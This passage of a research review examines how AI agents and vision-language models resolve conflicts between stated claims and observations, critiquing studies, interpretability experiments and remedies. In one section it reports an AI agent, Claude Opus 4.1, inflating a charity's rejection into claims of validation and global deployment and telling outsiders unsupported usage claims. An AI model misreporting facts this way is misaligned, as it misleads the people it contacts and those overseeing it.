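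*Theory of Space* (2026) measures the same tendency more systematically. An agent explores a space, the experimenters move or turn some objects, and the agent revises its beliefs about the objects' positions and orientations. The inertia score for position is high if the agent's new estimate stays close to its old one and errs toward it. For orientation, the score is the share of turned objects that the agent still believes face the old way. Agents showed inertia with both text and images, but much more with images, especially for orientation. Some of that difference may come from the agents' trouble reading the images.

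### Agents doing laboratory research

The Science News article is mainly about *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, in which Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran scientific research agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, most of them in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution before the sample runs out. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, each with two kinds of surrounding software.

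The researchers studied the agents' reasoning by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and then mark which steps depended on which. The analysis covered 619 tasks, according to Science News.

| Pattern | Share of analysed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
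| The agent states a hypothesis without a test for it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| The agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 per cent figure counts runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so a long run with one unused result counts as much as a run in which the agent ignored everything. The rate was 82 per cent in the procedural domains and 60 per cent in those that required hypotheses. If stubbornness were the main cause, the rate would probably be higher where the agent had a hypothesis to defend. In a procedure, many results only confirm that a step worked, and an agent can reasonably move on without comment.

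The 26 per cent is also a share of all analysed runs, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise. Science News describes the figure as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, but that rate should count only the cases in which agents had such evidence.

Agents may also change course without writing it down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and revising it. An annotator would find no update in such a record even if the evidence had led the agent to abandon an idea. The larger study is also limited because its annotator was one of the three models under test. It is good evidence that these agents rarely reason like careful scientists in their written records, but it doesn't measure how much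 weight they gave to a contradictory result.

### Useful information that goes unused

Agents also neglect what they find when they have no earlier belief to defend. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution.

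Agents came across the file in 79 to 81 per cent of the Terminal-Bench runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, they saw the documentation in over 90 per cent of runs but used the command it described in fewer than 7 per cent. The documentation counts as testimony because it states what a command does. The agents ignored it even though no observation contradicted it. Neither a preference for testimony nor loyalty to an earlier belief would predict this.

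Some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, or because they suspected a trap. More reasoning made them more likely to use it on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b, once it had found the file, used it 18 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 46 per cent at high effort. On AppWorld, the model's use of the solution stayed near zero at every effort level.

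A false statement can even make agents check more carefully. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were about to do something consequential, such as cancel a reservation or delete a folder, in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. When a search gave a count of two matching records but displayed only one, most of 36 earlier agents acted on the one displayed. When it displayed both, most stopped. The agents neglected the count in their own search results, although no user had claimed that there was only one match.

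In other tests, the user claimed that a record such as a folder was empty when it held one item. Agents stopped about as often when the search gave only a count as when it gave a full listing, and they were mostly less likely to act than when the user had made no claim. The claim may have helped by giving agents a specific fact to check. When the search only counted a second record, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened it and then never went ahead with the action.

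### A rejection that became an endorsement

A case from the AI Village seems at first to favour the testimony explanation. The Village is a long-running project in which agents based on models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how the Village's Claude agents emailed charities to promote a benefits eligibility checker. Only Heifer International answered, sending separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

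Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof". Opus had correctly understood the rejection it received. Its notes, which the software adds to every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's favourable claim. Opus's emails combined the two at first. Over dozens of messages, Opus relied increasingly on the favourable claim and expanded it, eventually writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

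This is a single case without a control, and trust in a colleague is only one possible cause. The two notes don't strictly contradict each other, because a charity could praise a tool and still decline it. Opus's task was also to promote the tool, which may have led it to exaggerate. Opus later told outsiders that many teachers were already using a puzzle game the agents were promoting, although no colleague had supplied a misleading endorsement of the game. A useful control would have been a copy of Opus with the same task and rejection but without Sonnet's claim in its notes.

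### The agent's own belief against another's statement

An experiment could separate the two explanations by presenting the same false claim either as the agent's own earlier belief or as someone else's statement, then showing the agent the same contradictory observation. If models favour testimony, they should reject the observation more often when the claim came from someone else. If they underweight new observations in general, they should reject it about equally often in both cases. No published experiment appears to do exactly this, but several include parts of the design.

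The closest study is *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and then chose again. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The second prompt either showed the first answer or hid it. In a further version, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model.

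| Version | Changes answer when the first answer is hidden | Changes answer when the first answer is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own answer | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma's own answer, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, even though the answer contained no new information. Showing it the same kind of answer under another model's name had no clear effect. For the invented cities, the prompt listed all the latitudes Gemma needed, so its tendency to keep its answer doesn't depend on having learned the facts in training.

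If the same held for observations, agents would resist those that contradict their own beliefs more than those that contradict someone else's. But the opposing input here was advice, a form of testimony, and Gemma gave it too much weight. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as an ideal observer's calculation required, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. The same model can therefore stick to its own answer and overreact to a contrary statement, so the two explanations can both be true.

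*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same errors in either the model's own output or outside text. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. This blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across models and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence against each error was in the problem itself, not in a later observation.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented a planted moral judgement as the model's own, the user's or another AI's. Models stuck to the judgement most often when it was presented as their own and least often when it was presented as another AI's. These differences were much smaller in the five newer models, so whether a view is presented as the model's own may matter less in current systems. The study also used moral judgements, which no observation could settle.

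Other results are hard to explain by inertia alone. In *KC-Bench* (2026), a database returned a valid phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, first concluded correctly that the old number had expired, but used it after the user insisted. They followed the user over both their own earlier conclusion and the database record behind it, though they may have treated the user's insistence as an instruction rather than as evidence.

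Models can also readily accept a new result from a tool. Shapira and colleagues gave models a false answer, either through a lookup tool the model called or through a user who said the tool had returned it. For most models, the user's report had nearly as much influence as the tool's output. The pattern was broadly the same when the model had already committed to an answer. This is evidence against a general reluctance to use new observations.

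In the missing experiment, an agent could reasonably be influenced somewhat more by another agent's statement than by a repetition of its own earlier belief. That belief already reflects the evidence the agent had, so repeating it should add nothing, whereas the other agent's statement may carry new information. The experimenters would have to state how reliable the speaker is to tell whether the effect was too large.

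## What happens inside the model

When a model wrongly follows testimony over observation, the observation may never have reached the part of the computation that picks the answer, or it may have reached that part but had less influence than the testimony. These failures need different remedies, because telling a model to trust its sensors can't help if the sensor data never reached that part.

Researchers need access to the model's internal state to tell these failures apart. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token by comparing the final token's hidden state with a stored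 vector for each candidate.

### Whether sensor data reach the decision

Zhang and colleagues used this last step to explain why the models in the smartwatch study almost always sided with the wearer about his activity. The models had to answer A, B, C or D. Before scoring the letters, they rescale the final hidden state h to a fixed length, so the score of letter k is:

score of k = √d × (w_k · h / |h|) + b_k

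Here d is the number of entries in h, w_k is the stored vector for letter k, and b_k is a constant. Increasing the magnitude of h without changing its direction changes none of the scores, so a source of information can change the answer only by turning h in a direction that favours one letter over another.

Only a few directions in the hidden state affect the answer. The hidden states had between 2,048 and 4,096 entries, while the vectors for the four answer letters span at most four dimensions. A source can therefore change the hidden state a lot without affecting the answer.

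To measure how much of a source's effect bears on the answer, the researchers recorded h with the question alone and again with one source added. They removed the part of the change that only made h longer or shorter, and called the rest δ. The Context Integration Ratio is then:

ratio = |part of δ in the letters' dimensions| / |δ|

A change in a random direction would have a ratio of about √(4/(d−1)), which is 0.031 for the largest hidden states. On the activity items, the ratio was 0.027 to 0.080 for the sensor data and 0.066 to 0.165 for the wearer's claim. The table compares the larger of the two activity sets with the health items, on which models sided with the wearer much less.

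| Model | Random change | Activity: sensors | Activity: wearer | Health: sensors | Health: wearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.178 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.112 | 0.047 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that numerical sensor data do not enter the model's decision. They measured the sensor ratio on prompts that left out the wearer's claim, so the claim could not have overridden the sensor data. A low ratio therefore does suggest that the data did not enter the decision.

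The figures support the conclusion less consistently than the study implies. On the activity items, only Llama's sensor ratio is as low as a random change would produce. The other three models' ratios are 1.4 to 2.3 times as high. The health items are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the models relied on the sensors more because the readings had become easier to use, the sensor ratio should have risen. It more than doubled for Qwen3-4B but barely moved for GLM-4-9B. In every model except Qwen3-4B, the wearer's ratio changed more than the sensor ratio, falling by more than half, although his claim was in plain English both times.

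The ratio also leaves out the size of the change and which letter it favours. Developers can use it as a sign that a model may not be using a source, but it doesn't measure trust.

### Pushing the answer and removing the claim

For 802 wrong decisions, Zhang and colleagues then pushed the model's hidden state while it was answering, in the direction from the wearer's letter to the correct one. This flipped 80.2 per cent of the decisions to the correct answer. Pushes of the same size in random directions flipped none, so their true flip rate is below 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

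The study presents this as strong causal support for its account. The result confirms the geometry but reveals little about the sensors. The researchers calculated the direction from the letters' stored vectors and the answer key, so a large enough push along it was bound to raise the correct letter's score above the wearer's. A push towards an answer that neither source supported would probably have worked as well.

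In a more informative experiment, the researchers removed the answer-relevant part of the wearer's claim from the hidden state and added nothing in its place. If the hidden state had also held the sensor evidence and the claim had merely outweighed it, the models should then have given the answer the sensors supported. Accuracy on the activity items rose from at most 1.6 per cent to between 4.7 and 30.0 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The models therefore seem to have had little sensor evidence to use.

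The result was different for the smart-home logs. When the researchers removed the claim, accuracy was between 43.8 and 62.5 per cent, compared with 8.3 to 41.7 per cent when they removed a random component of the same size. Some information from the event log had probably reached the decision, but the claim had overridden it. The models may also have used a default guess about what people do at home, so the logs may not account for all of the improvement.

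The study also predicts how strongly each model prefers the sensors' answer to the wearer's by adding the default preference, the effect of each source and an interaction between them. The predictions correlate with the actual preferences at 0.79 to 1.00. But the study calculates the interaction as whatever the two separate sources leave unexplained in the combined hidden state, so a close fit is almost guaranteed and doesn't show that the model simply adds the sources together.

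### Erasing one value from a page's structure

In the screen study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found evidence of the other failure. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which followed a false page structure on about four in ten of the web-text questions. In 41 of these cases, they zeroed the input vectors of the tokens that spelled the false label in the structure, leaving the screenshot and the rest of the structure unchanged.

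The model switched to the label on the screen in 63 per cent of cases. It switched in 3 per cent when the researchers erased an equal number of random tokens from the structure, and in 2 per cent when they erased a different passage of the same length. Most of these errors therefore depended on the false label, not merely on the presence of a structure.

It is less certain that the new answer came from the screenshot. The model was choosing between two labels, so once the false label was gone it might have switched about half the time even without reading the screenshot. The 63 per cent is also well below the 86 per cent that the model got right from the screenshot alone. Repeating the erasure with the screenshot hidden would show how much the screenshot contributed.

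The researchers couldn't edit gpt-5.4's internal vectors, so they instead deleted the value from the structure's text and kept the surrounding context. The share of web-text answers that followed the structure fell from 55 to 14 per cent. If the model had been guessing between two labels, the share would have stayed near half, so the model probably got most of its correct answers from the screenshot.

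Erasure worked less well in other models. It switched 56 per cent of the answers in OS-Atlas-7B but only 30 per cent in InternVL3-8B, while erasing random tokens switched 5 and 8 per cent respectively. InternVL3-8B had the largest Perception-Fusion Gap of the seven models, yet erasure left most of its wrong answers unchanged. The false label was a string from elsewhere on the same page, so the model may still have read it there.

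On the desktop questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to say whether an item was an icon or a text label. Erasing the false value switched 5 per cent of the answers and random erasure switched 4 per cent, so copying one false value can't explain the errors there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues infer that the structure's influence is more spread out in these cases.

### What gradient attribution can prove

The same researchers used gradient attribution to check whether the models had processed the screenshot at all. This method estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer. It multiplies the token's value by the rate at which the answer's score would change if that value changed slightly.

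Whenever a model followed the structure in a web-text conflict, the image tokens had non-zero attribution. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attribution averaged 0.028 per image token when the model followed the structure and 0.034 when it followed the screen. The differences were smaller for the other two models tested. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models processed the visual evidence and then overrode it.

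A non-zero attribution shows that the model's answer depends on the screenshot in some way, but it doesn't prove that the model read the label. Almost every input to the network has some effect on the score, including blank background, and an average over the whole image doesn't isolate the few tokens that cover the label. The averages were also nearly the same whichever source the model followed, so they can't explain why it followed one rather than the other.

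Using gradients to compare the influence of images and text is even less reliable. The researchers calculated the structure's share of the total attribution, but rejected it as evidence because image and text tokens have different numerical scales. One version of the calculation attributed about 99 per cent to the structure almost regardless of how the model behaved, and another had almost no correlation with the answers. The erasure test avoids the difference in scale because it measures a change in the answer.

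### Reading the image and the caption from hidden states

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) give better evidence that a model can take in information from both sources. They paired photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked four 7-billion-parameter models either what the image showed or what the caption said. Because each question named a source, it had one correct answer regardless of how reliable that source was.

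The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a hidden state. One probe identified the object in the image and another identified the object in the caption. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, both were very accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question was about. A third probe distinguished matching from conflicting pairs almost perfectly in the final layers. The models' hidden states therefore contained information about the object in each source and about whether the two sources conflicted.

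A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so this result alone doesn't show that both sources could affect the answer. The probe for conflict may also have learned something narrower than disagreement in general. It did fairly well on pairs of objects that weren't in its training data, but very badly in the early layers when the training data included only one of the two.

Hua and colleagues next grouped the hidden states by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the images or the captions. The better the groups matched the source named in the question, relative to the other source, the more accurate the models tended to be, with a correlation of 0.94. On Pascal VOC, the groups in Qwen2.5-VL changed with the question, and the model identified 91.7 per cent of the images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which contains tiny photographs, the groups matched the captions even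 when the question was about the image, and accuracy was 31.4 per cent. The correlation uses hidden states from the last layer, which is so close to the answer that the groups and the answer would be expected to agree.

To get causal evidence, the researchers multiplied the output of individual attention heads at the final token. They found three kinds of head in Qwen2.5-VL. A router head promotes whichever source the question names, while image and caption heads each promote one source regardless of the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by 10.

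| Head amplified | Image question, Pascal VOC | Image question, CIFAR-10 | Caption question, Pascal VOC | Caption question, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
| Image head | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 90.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 |

A single head can move many answers from one source to the other, which would be hard to explain if the model had never taken in the losing source. But more than half of the image answers on CIFAR-10 stayed wrong, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. Multiplying a head's output by 10 also takes the model far outside its normal operation, so the experiment shows that the heads can influence the choice but not that they usually decide it.

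*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines whether models encode a picture more weakly when their answers contradict it. The pictures conflict with what models learned in training, for example by showing a blue banana. Across 3,451 model-item pairs, encoding strength predicted success with a score of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Failures were about as common with strong encodings as with weak ones.

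*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) traces the text's advantage over the image to the late layers. To rule out cases where the model misperceived the image, it keeps only the items that a model answers correctly in five trials when the text agrees with the image. This check is too lenient, because a model could take the answer from the text without using the image. In the smartwatch study, the layers that contributed most to the wearer's influence were also mostly in the last fifth of the network.

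### When the image wins

What a model sees can also override what it learned in training. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models pictures of scenes that contradicted this knowledge. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to continue the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. With it, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" rose to 26 per cent. Across about 430 pictures, the common-sense word scored higher than the word that matched the picture only 27 per cent of the time for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 24 per cent for Gemma3-12B.

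To find where the picture gained its advantage, Ortu and colleagues converted the outputs of intermediate components into scores for the two words. Attention blocks tended to favour the picture and MLP blocks common sense, most strongly in the upper layers. The researchers then selected the 20 heads that most favoured each side. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the heads that favoured the picture gave it 61 per cent of their attention at the final token, compared with 29 per cent for the heads that favoured common sense.

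Next, they changed how strongly these heads attended to the image and the text. Weakening the picture's influence raised the share of common-sense answers in LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 74 per cent, and the opposite change lowered it to 16 per cent. Doing the same to 100 random heads had no substantial effect. Suppressing image attention in the heads that favoured the picture did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about objects in photographs, so these heads seem to matter more for conflicts than for vision in general.

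These percentages measure which of two words scored higher, not what the model would have written. At the strongest setting, the common-sense word's average rank among all possible next tokens fell from 3 to 31. That setting also multiplied the image's attention weights by −2, though these weights are never negative in normal use. As with the heads in Hua and colleagues' study, the intervention is better evidence that the outcome can be controlled this way than that the model ordinarily works this way.

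In a more natural test, the researchers blanked out the 10 to 30 per cent of image patches that the picture-favouring heads attended to most. Common-sense answers became much more frequent, whereas blanking out random patches had little effect. In a check of 20 pictures with Gemma3-12B, attention from these heads was typically 4.4 times as strong on the odd object as on the background, compared with 1.7 times for gradient attribution. Gradients can therefore help locate the evidence in an image, but less precisely than these heads.

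The same model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, followed false text in 86 per cent of conflicts in Deng and colleagues' test with photographs. The two results are compatible because the wolf prompt contains no statement that the animal is howling at the moon. The model seems to favour explicit false statements over pictures, and pictures over common sense, although the two tests used different pictures and scoring.

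Relying on a picture can also cause errors. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge when given a picture that contradicted it. They scored 86 to 96 per cent without a conflict but only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent with one, because they reported what the picture showed. The larger models did better. Qwen-VL scored 17.7 per cent with 3 billion parameters and 55.7 per cent with 7 billion. These errors are the opposite of what we would expect if models generally discounted images.

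### Matching the failure to the input

Raw motion data are the clearest case of an observation that models never take into account, since they did not give the answer the sensors supported even when the wearer's claim was removed. Models usually do take captions, legible labels and ordinary photographs into account, but sometimes still follow what they are told. For ghost elements on a phone screen, the cause of the failure may depend on the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often misread the screenshot, while InternVL3-8B usually read it correctly and then followed the structure instead.

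Even for the motion data, it is unclear where the information gets lost. The model may fail to work out the activity from the numbers, or it may work it out at earlier tokens but fail to pass it to the final one. The Context Integration Ratio can't distinguish these possibilities because it uses only the last hidden state. Linear probes on the sensor data tokens could distinguish them by testing whether the activity is recoverable there.

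### Explanations from training

Zhang and colleagues attribute the smartwatch result mainly to training on natural language and to tokenizers that split decimals into fragments. Decimals alone can't be the cause, because the models in Carletti and colleagues' experiment predicted risk very well from lists of decimals, which they also received as tokens. The unexplained names of the motion features, or the need to combine 14 of them, may matter as much. Rewriting the sensor data in words raised Llama's ratio only from 0.045 to 0.058, so changing the format left most of the difficulty in place.

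An excess of text in training can't by itself determine which source a model will favour. All four models that Hua and colleagues tested contain a language model, yet InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision leaned towards images. This is a difficulty for Deng and colleagues' suggestion that models favour text because they train on far more of it.

Neither the screen study nor the smartwatch study compared the same model before and after fine-tuning on page structures or training on human preferences, so the effects of both kinds of training on how models handle these conflicts also remain untested.

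Models may also have learned to rely on captions and page structures because these are usually correct in the training data. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on data that differ only in how often the text is wrong, then comparing their answers and the behaviour of their attention heads. Deng and colleagues reduced text-following by fine-tuning, which shows that training can change the tendency but doesn't establish that the original training data caused it.

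## Remedies that have been tested

A remedy can lower a model's text-following rate by making the model better at recognising false testimony or by making it rely less on testimony in general. Both would look equally successful in most conflict tests, because the observation in those tests is always right. In use, however, sensors fail, screenshots go out of date and models misread pictures. A model that only trusts testimony less would then reject a statement that could have corrected it.

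To tell the two apart, one can compare how the model treats true and false testimony:

discernment = share of conflicts in which the model follows true testimony − share in which it follows false testimony

Suppose a model follows true testimony 90 per cent of the time and false testimony 80 per cent of the time. Its discernment, the difference between these shares, is 10 points. A remedy that lowers the shares to 30 and 20 per cent prevents three-quarters of the errors that false testimony caused, but discernment stays at 10 points and the model rejects most true statements. A remedy that lowers only the share for false testimony, to 20 per cent, raises discernment to 70 points. The swap effect that Zhang, Jiang and Lu used with observers' track records is a similar measure to discernment. Few trials of remedies report both shares.

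### Telling the model which source to trust

The easiest remedy is an instruction. In the screen study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues told gpt-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source. Its Perception-Fusion Gap, which had been 0.51 for web text and 0.27 for desktop graphics, fell to 0.05 for both. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model followed the structure under this and other prompts.

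| Prompt | Web text | Desktop graphics | Possible ghost elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55 | 32 | 30 |
| Screenshot placed first | 24 | 23 | 30 |
| Structure labelled as stale | 8 | 12 | 34 |
| Screenshot declared authoritative | 10 | 12 | 28 |

None of the prompts made much difference for possible ghost elements. Auditors confirmed fewer than half of the larger set as absent, so many of those elements may have been on the screen, and following the structure may often have been correct. The effect of placing the screenshot first is harder to explain, because Li, Wang and colleagues found that pictures had more influence when they came last. Developers would need to test the order on their own model and prompt.

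This kind of instruction doesn't make the model better at judging which source is right, because it gives the answer in advance. If the page had changed after the screenshot was taken, making the structure newer, the same instruction would steer the model towards the outdated value. The label that marks the structure as stale is closer to the information an ideal observer would use, provided the software adds it only when it is true.

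A similar instruction had almost no effect on actions. In browser tasks with swapped labels, four open-weight models clicked the element named by the false list 93 to 98 per cent of the time without the instruction and 92 to 97 per cent with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents answering with a number from the list of elements. To act on the screenshot, an agent would have to find the label in the picture, estimate its position, and pick the list entry with matching coordinates even though that entry's text was wrong. Picking the entry whose text matches the task is much easier. Their comparison of answer formats supports this explanation.

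The two results also come from different models, since the researchers tested the instruction on gpt-5.4's answers to questions and on the open-weight models' clicks. The open-weight models may respond less to such instructions. Deng and colleagues found some evidence of this with photographs, where the models had no list to choose from. An instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text from 28.7 to 34.3 per cent, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8 to 54.8 per cent. The answer format is therefore probably only part of the reason the two results differ. Testing gpt-5.4 with the instruction on the same clicks would show how much the format contributes.

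### Checking the pixels before a click

Software can also check an action before carrying it out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared two such checks on the same tasks used to test the instruction. The certificate check crops the screenshot around the element the agent proposes to click and asks the model whether the crop shows the target. If it doesn't, the software refuses the action. The consistency gate starts with the same check, but if the crop doesn't show the target, it searches the other elements on the screen for one whose pixels do.

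The table gives the range over four open-weight models when labels were swapped, in per cent.

| Remedy | Browser: clicks falsely named element | Browser: all errors | Phone: clicks falsely named element | Phone: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98 | 96–100 | 66–95 | 94–98 |
| Instruction | 92–97 | 95–100 | 62–95 | 95–98 |
| Certificate check | 22–38 | 96–100 | 14–36 | 96–99 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43 | 56–75 | 55–77 | 68–94 |

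The certificate check refused 59 to 77 per cent of the conflicted browser actions. Refusals count as errors, so the check's error rate stays close to 100 per cent, even though refusing is much safer than pressing the wrong button. When the false entry was a stale element with nothing visible behind it, the models clicked it 69 to 95 per cent of the time without a remedy and never with the certificate check.

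The check requires one extra query per action and refuses some correct actions. When the screenshot and the structure agreed, errors rose to between 6 and 10 per cent in the browser and up to 48 per cent on the phone. An agent that refused nearly half of its correct taps would be little use, so the check would suit occasional risky actions better than routine ones.

In the browser, the consistency gate cut errors by 24 points for OS-Atlas-7B and by 44 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the other two models in between. It needed about two extra queries per action and changed the error rate by at most 4 points when the sources agreed. Of the three remedies, only the gate substantially increased the number of correct clicks, but more than half of the actions still failed when the sources conflicted.

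The gate did much worse on the phone's crowded screens. It needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action and cut errors by only 3 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, 13 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 14 for InternVL3-8B and 28 for OS-Atlas-7B. It also let through many more taps on the falsely named element than the certificate check did. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gate refused none of the conflicted taps and 77 per cent reached the wrong element, compared with 14 per cent under the certificate check, which refused 80 per cent.

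Both remedies begin with the same check, so the gate must have caught most of these taps and then returned to the false element after its search. It may fall back on the agent's original choice when it finds nothing better. A gate that refused to tap in those cases might keep most of the certificate check's safety and still complete some tasks, but the comparison did not include one.

Both checks are more selective than an instruction because they let the agent use the structure when the pixels confirm it. But when the two disagree, both checks always go by the pixels. The screen study's blurred probes would test this weakness well, since models without any remedy answered nearly all of them correctly by relying on a correct structure. The certificate check would probably refuse a correct click on a blurred target, and the gate would search for a label that it couldn't read. The researchers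 didn't try either remedy on these probes.

The checks also depend on the structure's coordinates to decide where to crop. If the coordinates are wrong, the model inspects the wrong part of the screen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate does not protect against this.

### Describing the picture before reading the text

A false sentence might affect how a model interprets a picture, as well as which source it prefers afterwards. Lai and Huang designed a procedure called System-2 Visual Arbitration to prevent this. It uses two calls to the same model:

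1. The witness receives the picture and the question but not the text. It describes what it sees and gives its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. The arbiter receives the description, the confidence, the question and the text, but not the picture. It gives the final answer.

The prompt has the arbiter trust the description over a contradictory text when the witness's confidence is above 0.7. The arbiter may rely on the text or on general knowledge when confidence is below 0.4, or when the witness reports that the relevant evidence isn't visible. In other cases it weighs the description and the text, with a preference for the picture. No software enforces these thresholds, which are only guidance in the prompt. The procedure takes about 1.5 times as long as a single call.

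The table shows percentage accuracy on the pictures that contradict common sense. In the second column of results, the witness could also read the false text.

| Model | Single call, false text | Witness sees false text | Witness doesn't see false text | Witness doesn't see true text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 76.6 |
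| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 | 67.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

The procedure helped five of the six models and made Qwen3-Instruct almost 10 points worse. Hiding the text from the witness accounted for 20.5 points of GPT-5.1's improvement and added 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but Kimi-K2.5 did better when its witness could read the text. So for most of the models, a false sentence did only modest harm to the description.

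Lai and Huang also tried simpler methods on GPT-5.1. A two-call version without the arbiter's instructions reached only 11.8 per cent, so a second call alone is not enough. A single call reached 73.5 per cent when the prompt asked the model to list the visual evidence and the claims in the text separately, say whether they conflicted, and answer for the specific image. Most of the improvement therefore does not require a second call.

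Part of the improvement probably comes from the arbiter's prompt, which clarifies the benchmark's misleadingly worded questions by specifying that the answer should be about this image rather than what is typical. This clarification would help even a model that had understood the picture perfectly and answered the question as written.

The results give little sign that the procedure can recognise true text. If it could, it should do better with true text than with false text, but five of the six models did worse with true text, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 12 points. One possible reason is that a false sentence contradicts the description and alerts the arbiter to something unusual, whereas a true sentence raises no conflict, so the arbiter answers with the typical object. With true text, the procedure still improved on a single call for all six models, by 8 to 62 points, so its success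 with false text didn't come at the expense of true text.

The confidence thresholds are meant to protect against unclear pictures, but they may rarely take effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lai and Huang simulated a rule that used the arbiter's answer if the witness's confidence reached a threshold, and the single-call answer otherwise. Accuracy stayed near 79.9 per cent for every threshold up to 0.85 because the witness's confidence scores were mostly high. With such scores, a threshold of 0.4 will seldom trigger a fallback. The witness might give lower scores for blurred pictures, but the benchmark has no set of blurred pictures.

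The benefit also depends on the source of the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 improved from 68 per cent with a single call to 85 per cent with arbitration, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89 to 85 per cent, Kimi-K2.5 from 88 to 72, and Qwen3-Instruct from 84 to 68. Lai and Huang recommend testing a small sample from the intended model and text source before adopting the procedure. They also warn against always prioritising the image, since it may be better to ask for clarification or decline to answer when a picture is ambiguous or deceptive.

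### Fine-tuning on true and false text

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples, split equally among five kinds: text alone, a picture with a question, and a picture with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the results, in per cent, on new questions about everyday photographs.

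| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy, matching text | Accuracy, corrupted text | Text preference, matching text | Text preference, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | 79 | 92 | 29 | 86 | 86 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | 77 | 88 | 71 | 60 | 20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 86 | 93 | 51 | 13 | 29 |
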